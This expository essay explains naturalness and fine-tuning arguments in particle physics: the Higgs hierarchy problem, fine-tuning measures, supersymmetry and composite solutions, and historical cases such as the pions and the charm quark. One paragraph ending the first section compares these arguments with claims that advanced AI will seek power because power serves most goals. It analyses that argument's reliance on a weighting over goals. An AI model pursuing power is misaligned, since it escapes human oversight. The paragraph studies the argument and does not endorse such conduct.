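# Naturalness arguments in particle physics and what their record implies for AI risk arguments from generic goals

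## What does it mean for a constant of nature to be generic?

In particle physics, naturalness is the expectation that a theory's constants need no unexplained near-cancellation to match observation. Physicists have used it since the late 1970s to judge theories and to estimate the energies at which new particles should appear. Its best-known application concerns the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. Many physicists inferred from the Higgs boson's low mass that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, would also produce other new particles. The LHC's experiments discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 but had found none of the other expected particles when the collider shut down for an upgrade in June 2026.

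The inference was a genericity-based prediction: a prediction that the actual case will have a feature because most possible cases have it.

### The Standard Model and its constants

The Standard Model is the tested theory of the known elementary particles and three of the four forces: electromagnetism, the weak force behind some radioactive decays, and the strong force that binds atomic nuclei. It leaves out gravity. Its equations contain about twenty constants that physicists have to measure because the theory doesn't predict their values. Peskin (2025), in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?*, counts nine quark and lepton masses (protons consist of quarks, and the electron is a lepton), four numbers for the way quarks mix under the weak force, and an angle θ for the strong force. Two more constants describe the Higgs field and three give the strengths of the forces, which makes nineteen, and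 neutrino masses add a few more.

Physicists state these masses in units of energy. Every mass corresponds to an energy by Einstein's E = mc², and the two are the same number in units where the speed of light equals one. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. A GeV is a billion electronvolts, and a TeV is a thousand GeV. The proton's mass is about 1 GeV and the Higgs boson's is 125 GeV. The Planck scale, where quantum effects of gravity should become strong, is far higher, at about 10<sup>19</sup> GeV. Short distances correspond to high energies in the same system of units, so a more powerful collider resolves finer detail.

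A mass is large or small only in comparison with something else, so the discussion is about ratios. *Naturally Speaking* (Giudice, 2008) begins with the ratio between the constants that govern the weak force and gravity, which is about 1.7 × 10<sup>33</sup> as a pure number. A value is generic if most of the allowed possibilities, weighted in some stated way, have values like it. For pure numbers, physicists usually take that to mean "not too far from one". Anthony Zee's version of the rule, as reported in *Two Notions of Naturalness* (Williams, 2018), allows anything from about a thousandth to about a thousand.

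*Assumptions for Naturalness* (2019), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, explains that this rule and the ban on near-cancellation are the same expectation. If 1,000,001 and 1,000,000 nearly cancel and leave 1, the ratio of either number to the remainder is about a million.

### Effective field theories and their cutoffs

Physicists expect numbers near one partly because of how they view the Standard Model. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), prepared for the European particle physics strategy, describes it as the low-energy version of a more complete theory. This makes it an effective field theory, which is a theory meant to hold only up to some energy, with unknown physics above it. Its cutoff, written Λ, is the energy above which physicists no longer trust it.

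Kenneth Wilson brought this way of thinking into particle physics in the 1970s from the study of solids. The spacing between atoms in a crystal sets a shortest wavelength, and so a highest energy, for its vibrations. As Joshua Rosaler recounts in Nautilus' *Fine Tuning Is Just Fine*, Wilson proposed that theories of particles should also include vibrations only up to a cutoff. Physics above the cutoff affects the theory below it through a limited number of constants, which experiments can measure. Giudice compares this to thermodynamics, which describes a gas by temperature and pressure without following its molecules.

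Such a theory relies on the assumption that its pure numbers are near one. Unknown physics above Λ can add terms to the equations. At an energy E, each term contributes roughly a × (E/Λ)<sup>n−4</sup>, where n is a whole number that depends on the type of term and a is a pure number. At a hundredth of the cutoff energy, a term with n = 8 is suppressed by a factor of 10<sup>8</sup>, so physicists can safely ignore it if a is near one. If a could as easily be 10<sup>10</sup>, the term could contribute 100, and physicists could not tell from the suppression factor whether it was safe to ignore. Williams gives this as the respectable reason for expecting order-one numbers, in response to the suspicion that the rule is numerology.

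### The four parts of the prediction

A genericity-based prediction needs:

- a space of possibilities, here all the combinations of values that the constants could have
- a weighting, meaning the probability distribution or measure that gives "most" its meaning over that space
- a feature that most of the possibilities share under that weighting
- a reason to treat the actual case as a draw from the space.

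Rosaler imagines someone tossing a handful of sand onto a dark surface, where the grains form the famous picture of Albert Einstein sticking out his tongue. The possibilities are the arrangements of the grains, and hardly any of them look like Einstein. The toss justifies treating the result as a draw from these possibilities, and a careless toss favours no arrangement much over another. An onlooker would therefore suspect a hidden cause, perhaps iron in the grains and a magnet under the surface.

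Nobody has observed a random process that sets the constants of nature, and physicists dispute whether their possible values can be given a probability weighting at all. Even the space of possible values is less definite than it looks. By Peskin's count, the Standard Model's equations for the masses and mixing of quarks and leptons contain 54 numbers, but only 14 of them could have any observable effect, because redefining the fields removes the rest. A weighting spread evenly over the 54 need not be even over the 14.

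### Mechanisms and selection effects

When a constant is far from generic, it may be a coincidence. Physicists who want an explanation usually look for a mechanism or a selection effect. *Naturalness* (Craig 2022) retells a puzzle of Paul Dirac's from the 1930s, for which physicists have since offered both kinds of explanation.

Dirac wondered why the proton is some 10<sup>19</sup> times lighter than the Planck scale. The resulting measure of gravity's weakness, about 5 × 10<sup>−39</sup>, seemed to match another extreme number, the age of the universe in units suited to the proton. Dirac concluded, wrongly, that gravity weakens as the universe ages. Giudice notes that if gravity had been stronger in the past, the Sun would have boiled the oceans when life already existed.

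A mechanism explains why the proton is so light. The strong force strengthens only slowly as energy falls, so if it has moderate strength at very high energy, it becomes strong enough to bind quarks only at an exponentially lower energy. This makes the proton light without any quantities having to cancel, because an ordinary number in an exponent can produce a tiny ratio, as e<sup>−44</sup> is about 10<sup>−19</sup>.

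In 1961 Robert Dicke gave a different explanation for the match with the age of the universe. Observers need heavy elements, which stars take a long time to make, and they need some stars still burning. They can therefore exist only when the age of the universe is roughly in the range that had struck Dirac. This is a selection effect, a condition that limits which possibilities anyone can observe. In Giudice's illustration, Chinese people outnumber the inhabitants of Mount Athos, a Greek peninsula of monasteries, by a million to one, yet a visitor walking there should expect to meet an Orthodox monk.

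A selection effect explains something only if there is a range of cases to select from. Dicke's range was uncontroversial, since one universe passes through many ages. Craig points out that for a constant that never changes, the explanation requires something like other universes where it has other values, plus assumptions about how those values are distributed. A selection effect keeps the original weighting of possible values but counts only those that could be observed, whereas a mechanism replaces the weighting with one under which the observed value is ordinary.

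### Three meanings of naturalness

Physicists use "naturalness" for at least three ideas: a criterion about symmetry, a claim about energy scales, and a numerical score. *What Naturalness Measures* (Profumo, 2026) distinguishes them.

Under the symmetry criterion, which 't Hooft (1980) proposed in *Naturalness, Chiral Symmetry, and Spontaneous Chiral Symmetry Breaking*, a constant can be very small only if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetric. 't Hooft offered this as a conjecture and called it a "dogma". Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander (2025) cite this wording in *The life cycle of scientific principles* as a sign of the criterion's provisional status.

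The electron's mass meets the criterion. An electron has a left-handed and a right-handed component, and its mass is what couples them. Without the mass, one could alter each component separately and leave the equations unchanged, which is called chiral symmetry. Any quantum correction to the mass must therefore vanish when the mass itself does, so the correction is proportional to the mass. Victor Weisskopf's calculation from the 1930s, in modern notation, gives a correction of

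(3α/2π) × m × ln(Λ/m),

where m is the electron's mass and α, about 1/137, is the strength of electromagnetism. Even with Λ at the Planck scale, some 10<sup>22</sup> times the electron's mass, this is only about 18 percent of m. The symmetry does not explain why the electron is light in the first place, but it does explain why a light electron stays light. The Higgs boson has no such protection in the Standard Model.

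Profumo draws a weaker conclusion from such cases than 't Hooft did. A symmetry can protect a small constant, but this does not imply that a small constant without one is forbidden or improbable.

Naturalness can be read as the claim that low-energy physics should not depend delicately on unknown physics at much higher energies. In 1979, Leonard Susskind expressed this as a requirement that observable properties be "stable against minute variations of the fundamental parameters". Ordinary matter offers some support for this idea, since the properties of a block of metal rarely depend on the exact values of its atomic constants. Williams regards this "autonomy of scales" as the idea underlying both 't Hooft's criterion and the preference for numbers near one, and thinks effective field theory gives good but defeasible grounds for it. Theorems show that the effects of heavy particles can be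 absorbed into the constants of the low-energy theory, apart from small corrections. But they don't limit how far those constants shift, and the size of that shift is what matters for the Higgs mass.

The score is a fine-tuning measure, a number for how strongly an observed quantity responds to small fractional changes in a theory's inputs. Riccardo Barbieri and Giudice introduced the standard one in 1988. For an observed quantity O and an input p it is

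Δ = |(p/O) × (∂O/∂p)|,

and a theory's overall score is the largest Δ among its inputs. If Δ is 100, changing p by a hundredth of a percent changes O by one percent. Giudice reads a score of 10 as tuning at the 10 percent level and a score of 100 as tuning at 1 percent.

A score can be high without any cancellation. If O is p<sup>50</sup>, the score is 50 for every value of p, although nothing cancels and no value of p is special. The score also depends on which inputs the physicist treats as fundamental. Drawing a conclusion about probability from the score requires a further assumption, which an example with two numbers can illustrate.

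### Why the argument needs a weighting

*Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* (Wells 2018) uses a model with two inputs to represent fine-tuning problems in general. The inputs, a and b, each lie between 0 and 1, and the observed quantity is z = a − b. The possible pairs (a, b) fill a square, and the pairs that cancel exactly lie on its diagonal.

Exact cancellation is exceptional in a sense that doesn't involve probability. The sense comes from topology, which deals with nearness but not with size. The pairs with a ≠ b form a set that is open, meaning that any small enough change to such a pair leaves a and b unequal, and dense, meaning that an arbitrarily small change can make any equal pair unequal. Mathematicians call a property generic if it holds on an open and dense set.

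But physicists are trying to explain a near cancellation, not an exact one, since the Higgs mass is small compared with the Planck scale though not zero. The relevant pairs are those where a and b nearly agree, say to within a thousandth, and they fill a thin strip around the diagonal. The inside of the strip is an open region, so a pair there stays there under small enough nudges, just as a pair well outside stays outside. Topology therefore gives no grounds for calling the strip negligible. To call it rare, we have to compare its size with the size of the square, which requires a weighting over the pairs.

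Wells starts with an even distribution over the square of possible values of a and b, so the probability of a region is its area. The score is the sum of the sensitivities to a and to b, which is (a + b)/|a − b|, so the pair 0.70 and 0.69 scores 139. Pairs that score above F take up 2/(F + 1) of the square. That is about 2 percent for scores above 100 and two in a million for scores above a million.

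Landing somewhere in the region is improbable, but each point in it is as likely as any point outside it, so the pair 0.70 and 0.69 is no less likely than 0.70 and 0.20. Wells also insists that the region be fixed in advance, since anyone can draw a tiny box around a point after seeing where it fell. Wells thinks fine-tuning meets this requirement because a general formula defines the region.

How much the choice of weighting matters depends on how concentrated the weighting is. If a and b range evenly from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, the chance of a high score roughly triples, which makes little difference to an argument about one part in a million. But if some unknown process always sets b within a tenth of a percent of a, every pair scores about 2,000 or more, and we should expect near-cancellation. Wells grants that nobody can rule out such a concentrated weighting, but adds that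 it would point to a deeper, undiscovered principle. That seems right, but it means the argument gives us a reason to look for an explanation and little evidence about whether that explanation involves new particles.

Topological and weighted senses of "most" can also conflict. Suppose we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and place an interval of length ε/2<sup>n</sup> around the nth one. Together the intervals form an open, dense set, but their total length is at most ε, which can be as small as we like. *Prevalence*, a mathematical paper on what "almost every" should mean in infinite-dimensional spaces, gives the more extreme example of the Liouville numbers, which are irrational numbers that fractions approximate unusually well. They are topologically typical but have total length zero. Such conflicts may be uncommon in practice. *Adaptation of the generic PDE's results to the notion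 of prevalence* (2008) found that all the known genericity results for partial differential equations also hold in a sense closer to probability.

Some arguments about the goals of future AI systems have the same form. People who worry that advanced AI will seek power often reason that power would be useful for most of the goals an AI could have. This argument needs a weighting over possible goals, just as the physics argument needs one over possible constants. It also needs a reason to treat the goals that training produces as a random draw from that weighting, which is open to dispute because developers choose the training with particular goals in mind. Particle physicists relied on this kind of reasoning for decades and then built a collider that could test it, so their experience may be useful to people on either side of the argument about AI.

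## Why was the Higgs mass expected to be far larger than it is?

The hierarchy problem is the question of why the Higgs mass is so far below the highest energy scales in physics. At 125 GeV, it is about 10<sup>17</sup> times smaller than the Planck scale. The proton is lighter still, but the strong force explains its mass without large contributions having to cancel. Physicists know of no such explanation for the Higgs mass, and a standard calculation suggests that the effects of other particles should raise it to roughly the highest of these scales.

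### The Higgs field and its mass term

In modern physics, particles are ripples in fields, which have a value at every point in space. Most fields are zero in empty space because any other value would cost energy. The Higgs field is an exception. Peskin writes the energy density of a uniform Higgs field Φ as

V(Φ) = μ²|Φ|² + λ|Φ|<sup>4</sup>.

The positive number λ, about 0.13, measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. The mass term μ² is a constant in units of mass squared, though it can be negative despite the notation. The energy is lowest at zero field if μ² is positive. If μ² is negative, the energy first falls as the field grows, then rises because the λ term grows faster than the μ² term, so the minimum lies at |Φ| = √(−μ²/2λ). Measurements of the weak force give 174 GeV for this value. A much more negative μ² would raise both this value and the masses that other particles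 get from the field.

The Higgs boson is a ripple around the minimum of the Higgs potential, and to a first approximation its squared mass is −2μ². A mass of 125 GeV implies a μ² of about −(88 GeV)². Martin's *A Supersymmetry Primer* gives −(92.9 GeV)² after including quantum corrections, and Peskin rounds this to −(100 GeV)².

### The size of the quantum correction

Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space. The energy of the top quark field's fluctuations, for example, depends on the value of the Higgs field, and this changes μ². Physicists calculate such effects with diagrams that contain closed loops, starting with those that have only one. If fluctuations above a cutoff Λ are left out, Peskin's one-loop result is

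μ² = μ²<sub>bare</sub> − (3y²/8π²)Λ² + (3λ/8π²)Λ² + ((9α<sub>w</sub> + 3α′)/16π)Λ² + …

where:

- μ² on the left is the value that experiments determine
- μ²<sub>bare</sub> is the value in the theory's equations before anyone adds the effects of fluctuations
- y is the strength of the top quark's interaction with the Higgs field, which is close to 1 because the top quark's mass of 173 GeV is roughly y × 174 GeV
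- α<sub>w</sub> and α′ are the strengths of the two forces that underlie the weak force and electromagnetism
- the dots stand for smaller terms.

The corrections grow as Λ² because there are so many high-energy fluctuations. A fluctuation of momentum k contributes in proportion to 1/k², but the number of fluctuations with momentum up to k grows as k<sup>4</sup> in four-dimensional spacetime. For the electron, chiral symmetry removes this quadratic growth, so the corrections to its mass grow only logarithmically with Λ.

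The top-quark term is the largest. With the measured values of λ, α<sub>w</sub> and α′, the other terms offset about a third of it. Peskin points out that different new physics might end the growth of each term, so the cutoffs could differ and there is no reason to expect the terms to cancel.

For y = 1, the factor 3/8π² is 0.038, which gives these values:

| Cutoff Λ | Top-quark term | Ratio to the observed (100 GeV)² |
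|---|---|---|
| 0.51 TeV | (100 GeV)² | 1 |
| 10 TeV | (1.9 TeV)² | 380 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> GeV | (1.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> GeV)² | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1.22 × 10<sup>19</sup> GeV (Planck scale) | (2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> GeV)² | 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> |

Martin's more exact inputs, 0.94 for y and 92.9 GeV for the mass, hardly change the first row.

A large correction doesn't contradict any measurement, because physicists can choose μ²<sub>bare</sub> to compensate for it. With a cutoff of 10 TeV, the correction is −380 in units of (100 GeV)², so the bare value has to be 379 to give a total of −1. If the bare value were 1 percent higher, μ² would be positive and the Higgs field would be zero in empty space. With a cutoff at the Planck scale, the bare value and the correction have to agree to about 32 digits.

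This difference is the a − b in Wells's two-number model. Under that model's even weighting, the chance of a cancellation this close is about 0.3 percent if the cutoff is 10 TeV and about 2 in 10<sup>33</sup> if it is the Planck scale. The argument is therefore far stronger if the Standard Model holds up to the Planck scale than if something replaces it at 10 TeV.

Published figures for the Planck-scale tuning mostly run from 1 part in 10<sup>30</sup> to 1 part in 10<sup>34</sup>, depending on which factors are included and which definition of the Planck scale is used. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000* (Dimopoulos, 2026), a memoir by one of the physicists who developed supersymmetric theories, puts the weak force's energy scale 17 orders of magnitude below the Planck scale. Squaring that gap, because the equation contains squared masses, gives 10<sup>34</sup>. A textbook formula quoted in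 *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (Rosaler and Harlander, 2018) also gives 10<sup>34</sup>, because it leaves out the factor of 0.038. Craig includes that factor and finds 32 orders of magnitude. Martin's figure is about 30 because he uses the "reduced" Planck scale, which is five times lower. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (Wells, 2025) quotes 10<sup>36</sup>, but the energies it uses, 100 GeV and 10<sup>19</sup> GeV, give 10<sup>34</sup>.

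Susskind made the cutoff argument in 1979 and credited Wilson with the underlying idea. Wells notes that Susskind assumed the correct theory would not need such an adjustment, without explaining exactly why needing one is a problem. Wilson had suggested in 1971 that light particles of the Higgs boson's type were unlikely without some symmetry to protect them. In *The Origins of Lattice Gauge Theory* (2004), he called this a "blunder", because physics already contained unexpectedly large ratios, such as that between the masses of the muon and the electron. This example is evidence against a general rule that pure numbers should be near one, but it is weaker evidence against the argument from corrections, because chiral symmetry protects both the muon and the electron.

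### The problem without a cutoff

The same problem appears if we replace the cutoff with a definite heavy particle. Martin considers a particle of mass m<sub>S</sub> that has no spin, like the Higgs boson, and interacts with the Higgs field with strength λ<sub>S</sub>. It changes μ² by

(λ<sub>S</sub>/16π²) × [Λ² − 2m<sub>S</sub>² ln(Λ/m<sub>S</sub>) + …].

The m<sub>S</sub>² term remains even if we delete the Λ² term. If λ<sub>S</sub> is 1, the logarithm is about 1 and m<sub>S</sub> is 10<sup>16</sup> GeV, the correction is about 10<sup>26</sup> times the observed mass term. That value of m<sub>S</sub> is a typical energy for grand unified theories, which treat the Standard Model's three forces as one force at very high energy. Giudice writes that Eldad Gildener and Steven Weinberg drew attention to the problem in these theories in 1976, and some physicists still find this version easier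 to accept because it involves no cutoff.

A heavy particle can affect the Higgs mass without interacting directly with the Higgs field. Martin's second example is a heavy fermion (the class of particles that includes quarks and electrons) that interacts with the Higgs boson only through a force that acts on both. If that is the weak force, the correction carries an extra factor of about 10<sup>−5</sup>, but a fermion with a squared mass of 10<sup>32</sup> GeV² would still produce a correction far larger than the Higgs boson's own squared mass.

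Vissani (1997), in *Do experiments suggest a hierarchy problem?*, worked out a case with some experimental motivation. Neutrinos have tiny masses, and in one popular explanation, the see-saw model, each light neutrino owes its small mass to a very heavy partner of mass M. The light neutrino's mass is m<sub>ν</sub> = (y<sub>ν</sub>v)²/M, where v is 174 GeV and y<sub>ν</sub> is the strength of the neutrinos' interaction with the Higgs field. The heavy partner changes μ² by roughly

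(y<sub>ν</sub>²/4π²) × M² = m<sub>ν</sub>M³/(2πv)²,

times a logarithm. For a light neutrino of 0.003 electronvolts, the change stays below 1 TeV² only if M is below about 7 × 10<sup>7</sup> GeV. At an M of 10<sup>12</sup> GeV, it would be some 10<sup>14</sup> times the observed mass term. Vissani deliberately left the Planck scale out of the argument because nobody had a developed quantum theory of gravity. His example also shows that a heavy particle need not cause trouble if its interaction is weak enough: at the limit, y<sub>ν</sub> is less than a ten-thousandth.

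### The objection from dimensional regularization

Dimensional regularization is a way to handle sums over fluctuations that would otherwise be infinite. Physicists calculate in 4 − ε dimensions and let ε shrink to zero at the end. The method uses no cutoff, and it assigns zero to any integral that contains no mass, including the one behind the Λ² terms. This makes the hierarchy problem look like an artefact of using a cutoff. Peskin says that many students react this way. Wells did too in 2012, in a passage that *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) quotes.

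Weinberg, one of the founders of the Standard Model, may briefly have agreed that dimensional regularization removed the problem. Dimopoulos recalls that around 1979 Weinberg sent a few friends a preprint arguing this, then saw the difficulty, withdrew it and asked them to tear up their copies. Dimopoulos published this recollection almost half a century later, but it fits the state of the subject at the time. In their historical study *The Practice of Naturalness*, Borrelli and Castellani (2019) found that physicists in the early 1980s knew the Λ² terms vanished under dimensional regularization but still treated them as a sign of trouble.

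Dimensional regularization removes Λ² but not the squared masses of heavy particles. Koren (2020), in *The Hierarchy Problem*, uses the method to calculate the effect of a heavy particle on a light one. No Λ² appears in the calculation, yet the light particle's squared mass still receives a large correction proportional to the heavy particle's squared mass. Strassler (2013), in *(Un)Naturalness, Explained*, adds that some theories with no infinities have the same problem. Peskin concludes that the objection fails if any heavier particle affects the Higgs boson, including any that a quantum theory of gravity might require.

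The objection succeeds against the claim that the Standard Model is unnatural by itself. Craig accepts that if the Standard Model were the whole of physics, μ² would be a constant to measure. The hierarchy problem therefore depends on some heavier physics, and gravity is the main reason to expect it. Craig also considers the possibility that gravity does not affect the Higgs mass. Even then, the Standard Model could not hold at all energies, because the strength of one of its forces grows with energy and becomes infinite at around 10<sup>41</sup> GeV.

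Wells presents the heavy-particle version as a paradox. Its premises are that conventional quantum field theory holds up to just below the Planck scale, that nature has many undiscovered particles with masses up to that scale, that the constants have values assigned with no regard to their effects at low energy, and that extreme coincidences don't occur. Together these imply a Higgs mass near the Planck scale. The observed mass is far smaller, so something in the argument must be wrong. Wells compares the coincidence that a small Higgs mass would require to two galaxies of similar size whose numbers of stars differ by only a minute fraction of the total. The premise about the constants corresponds to the random draw in a genericity-based prediction. Shaposhnikov (2026), in *The Higgs boson, naturalness, and the Universe*, rejects an earlier step of the argument, maintaining that even the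 heavy-particle corrections are artefacts of how physicists calculate.

### How the proposed solutions work

Physicists who accepted the argument looked for something that would stop the correction from growing once Λ passed about half a TeV. In the main proposals, the mass M of new particles replaces Λ, so the remaining correction is roughly 0.038M². That is about 4 times the observed mass term if M is 1 TeV, 34 times if it is 3 TeV and 380 times if it is 10 TeV. Avoiding a close cancellation therefore requires new particles with masses near 1 TeV, and theorists later turned this requirement into mass limits for particular particles.

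In *Naturalness Hits a Snag with Higgs*, Craig compares the Higgs boson under the two leading proposals to particles whose masses physicists already understand. In supersymmetry it resembles the electron, and in composite theories it resembles the pion, a light particle made of a quark and an antiquark.

Supersymmetry relates fermions to bosons, the class that includes the Higgs boson and the particles that carry forces. Fluctuations of the two classes can shift μ² in opposite directions. In Martin's formulas, a fermion that interacts with the Higgs field with strength y contributes −(y²/8π²)Λ², or three times that for a quark, because quarks come in three varieties called colours. A spinless boson contributes +(λ<sub>S</sub>/16π²)Λ². If every fermion has two such bosons as partners and λ<sub>S</sub> = y², the Λ² terms cancel. Supersymmetry guarantees both these partners and this relation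 between the strengths. The particles it adds, one or more for each known particle, are called superpartners.

Dimopoulos explains the same protection through the Higgsino, the fermion that supersymmetry pairs with the Higgs boson. Supersymmetry ties the two particles' masses together, and chiral symmetry can keep the Higgsino light, so the Higgs boson stays light too.

If supersymmetry were exact, superpartners would have the same masses as the known particles, and physicists would have found them long ago. The symmetry must therefore be broken, with the superpartners heavier than the known particles. The Λ² terms still cancel, but a correction remains that is proportional to the difference between the squared masses of particle and superpartner, usually multiplied by a logarithm that makes it larger. Feng (2013), in *Naturalness and the Status of Supersymmetry*, therefore counts supersymmetry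 as a solution only if the superpartners are not far above the energy scale of the weak force. The same cancellation works for very heavy particles. In Vissani's neutrino example, M² is replaced by the difference between the squared masses of the heavy neutrino and its superpartner, which can be small even when both masses are very large.

A composite Higgs boson would consist of smaller particles held together by a new strong force. At energies high enough to resolve these constituents, the formula for an elementary Higgs field no longer applies, so the correction stops growing. Λ is then the energy scale of the new force, which could be far below the Planck scale for the same reason that the proton's mass is. But a strong force that makes one bound state generally makes others, whose masses should be near the force's energy scale.

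In the simplest theories of this kind, the Higgs boson would be about as heavy as the other bound states. In 1984, David B. Kaplan and Howard Georgi proposed a way to make it lighter. Their idea relies on spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which a system with many equivalent states of lowest energy settles into one of them. Moving between these states takes no energy, and the corresponding particles have no mass. If the symmetry is only approximate, they have a small mass, as pions do. Kaplan and Georgi suggested that the Higgs boson is such a particle. Later versions, called Little Higgs theories, add a heavy partner of the top quark that cancels the top quark's Λ² term. This partner is a fermion, unlike the top quark's superpartner.

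Extra dimensions of space offer several solutions. In the version that Dimopoulos, Nima Arkani-Hamed and Gia Dvali proposed in 1998, the Planck scale is not a fundamental energy at all. Gravity spreads into n additional dimensions of size R while the other forces stay in the familiar three, so gravity only looks weak. If gravity becomes strong at an energy M, the apparent Planck scale M<sub>P</sub> follows from

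M<sub>P</sub>² ≈ M<sup>n+2</sup>R<sup>n</sup>.

With two extra dimensions and an M of 1 TeV, R is about a millimetre. Experiments in the late 1980s had not ruled this out, because the best laboratory tests of Newton's law of gravity reached down only to about two centimetres. The cutoff is then near 1 TeV. At that energy, colliders should produce heavier copies of the graviton, the particle thought to carry gravity, or energy should disappear into the extra dimensions. Dimopoulos concedes that the theory replaces one unexplained ratio with another, since nothing explains why R is so large compared with the fundamental length.

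In another version, the extra dimension is curved so that the ratio between the two energy scales is exponentially large. Peskin describes another type, in which the Higgs field is one component of a force field that extends into a fifth dimension. This relationship cancels the Λ² terms. Heavier copies of the top quark, which correspond to its motion in the fifth dimension, limit what remains.

### Peskin's alternative

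Peskin thinks the hierarchy problem is fundamentally the question of what causes electroweak symmetry breaking, and that the usual presentation, with Λ set to the Planck scale, misses this. Electroweak symmetry breaking is what makes the weak force and electromagnetism so different. It happens because the Higgs field is nonzero in empty space, which gives mass to the particles that carry the weak force but not to the photon. The field would be zero if μ² were not negative. The Standard Model does not explain the symmetry breaking, because physicists insert a negative μ² to match observation.

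He takes the comparison with solids seriously. Magnets and superconductors also break symmetries spontaneously, and physicists had to find mechanisms to explain this because the laws governing atoms were already fixed and they could not add a new constant. In superconductors, electrons break the symmetry by forming pairs. In 1961, Yoichiro Nambu and Giovanni Jona-Lasinio proposed that a similar pairing breaks a symmetry of the strong force, and the modern theory of quarks later confirmed their proposal.

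Peskin's favoured candidate for what makes the Higgs field nonzero is the top quark, whose one-loop term has the negative sign that symmetry breaking requires. Intuitively, the sign is negative because a nonzero Higgs field gives the top quark mass, which lowers the energy of the top quark field in empty space. In supersymmetric theories, many spinless fields could in principle become nonzero, but the Higgs field is the one that does because its strong interaction with the top quark has the largest effect. Composite and extra-dimensional theories can use the top quark in a similar way.

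Peskin distinguishes the old puzzle about the Planck scale from the "little hierarchy problem", the question of why the particles responsible for the symmetry breaking are so much heavier than the Higgs boson. He thinks physicists can't properly address the first until they know which particles those are, but he sees better prospects for the second. A solution would need to produce only a modest gap, perhaps because two contributions to μ² partly cancel or because the symmetry breaks in two stages. Peskin admits that the existing models of this type look artificial.

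We can ask what mechanism makes μ² negative without assuming how likely each possible value was. But that mechanism could operate at 1 TeV or at a much higher energy. To conclude that experimenters should look for its particles near 1 TeV, we also have to assume that the contributions to μ² do not nearly cancel.

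## How had such arguments fared before the LHC?

Physicists had some evidence for the assumption that large contributions do not nearly cancel. It holds for several lighter particles, and in 1974 it helped two physicists estimate a quark's mass before the quark had been found. But it fails by a huge margin for the energy of empty space.

The particle cases all follow the same procedure. Physicists take a small measured quantity, calculate how much fluctuations up to a cutoff Λ would contribute to it, and find the Λ at which that contribution equals the measured quantity. Unless something cancels the contribution, new physics has to appear below that energy. For the top quark's contribution to the Higgs mass term, the procedure gives about half a TeV.

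### The electron and the positron

The energy in an electron's electric field adds to the electron's mass. If the electron were a ball of radius r, this energy would be about α/r in the units of particle physics. Giudice requires it to be less than the electron's mass of 0.511 MeV (a MeV is a million electronvolts). The radius must then be at least 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> metres, roughly the size of an atomic nucleus. Expressed as an energy, the limit is 137 × 0.511 MeV, or about 70 MeV. Including the magnetic energy of the electron's spin lowers the limit to about 3 MeV.

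New physics does appear below both limits. The positron, the electron's antiparticle, also has a mass of 0.511 MeV. In a theory with positrons, electron-positron pairs briefly appear in the vacuum, and their effect cancels the part of the self-energy that grows rapidly as r shrinks, leaving only Weisskopf's small logarithmic correction.

Dirac's relativistic theory of the electron required the positron, and Carl Anderson discovered it in 1932, before Weisskopf did his calculation. Nobody predicted it from a naturalness argument. The comparison with the Higgs boson came decades later, and Giudice credits it to Hitoshi Murayama.

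Weisskopf did make one forward-looking claim. According to Craig, Weisskopf repeated the calculation in 1939 for a charged particle without spin and found that nothing cancelled the large terms. He concluded that a theory of such particles might need "new features" at a critical energy. Experimenters had not yet found the pion, a particle of this kind.

### The pions and the rho meson

Charged pions have a mass of 139.6 MeV and neutral pions 135.0 MeV. The charged pion's electric field accounts for most of the difference. If pions were elementary, the difference between their squared masses would be

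m²(π<sup>±</sup>) − m²(π<sup>0</sup>) = (3α/4π)Λ².

The measured difference is (35.5 MeV)², so Λ is 850 MeV. The rho meson, another particle made of a quark and an antiquark, has a mass of about 770 MeV. At such energies a pion no longer behaves like a point, and its internal structure stops the correction from growing. Craig adds that a more precise calculation replaces the cutoff with the masses of the rho and a heavier related meson.

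The pion is the closest parallel to the Higgs boson, because it too has no spin and no chiral symmetry of the electron's kind. It also illustrates the composite solution to the hierarchy problem. But this argument, too, was reconstructed after the fact. Experimenters found the rho in 1961, and *Implications of the Higgs Boson and the LHC for the MSSM* (2013), which uses the pions to defend naturalness, concedes that nobody had predicted the rho's mass from the pion masses.

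### The kaons and the charm quark

Kaons are particles that contain a strange quark or its antiquark. The neutral kaon comes in a long-lived form, K<sub>L</sub>, and a short-lived form, K<sub>S</sub>, whose masses differ by only 7 parts in 10<sup>15</sup>. The difference arises because the weak force, acting twice, can turn a neutral kaon into its antiparticle. In a theory with only the up, down and strange quarks, Giudice gives it as

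ΔM/M = (G<sub>F</sub>²f<sub>K</sub>²/6π²) × sin²θ<sub>c</sub> × Λ²,

where:

- G<sub>F</sub>, about 1.17 × 10<sup>−5</sup> GeV<sup>−2</sup>, is the strength of the weak force at low energy
- f<sub>K</sub>, 114 MeV, comes from the rate at which kaons decay
- sin θ<sub>c</sub>, 0.22, measures how much the weak force mixes strange quarks with down quarks.

Setting this equal to the measured value gives a Λ of about 2 GeV. Craig uses a different numerical factor and gets 3 GeV.

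In 1970, Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani proposed a fourth quark, the charm quark, to explain why certain weak processes are so rare. Its contribution to the kaon mass difference cancels most of the up quark's, so the calculated difference grows with the square of the charm quark's mass instead of Λ². If the charm quark were too heavy, the result would exceed the measured difference. Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used this in 1974 to estimate that its mass was at most about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters announced the first particle containing charm quarks that November, and the quark's mass is about 1.2 GeV.

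A competing estimate in *K(l) → 2μ, K(l) → 2γ, and quark masses in gauge models* (1974) used the rates of two rare kaon decays instead of the mass difference, and put the charm quark's mass at about 5 GeV. In *Comment on calculations of the KL→μμ̄ decay rate in gauge theories* (1976), Gaillard, Lee and Robert Shrock found that another process dominates the decay into muons, so its rate sets no useful limit on the charm quark's mass. The mass difference still set a limit, though they now described that limit only as a few GeV.

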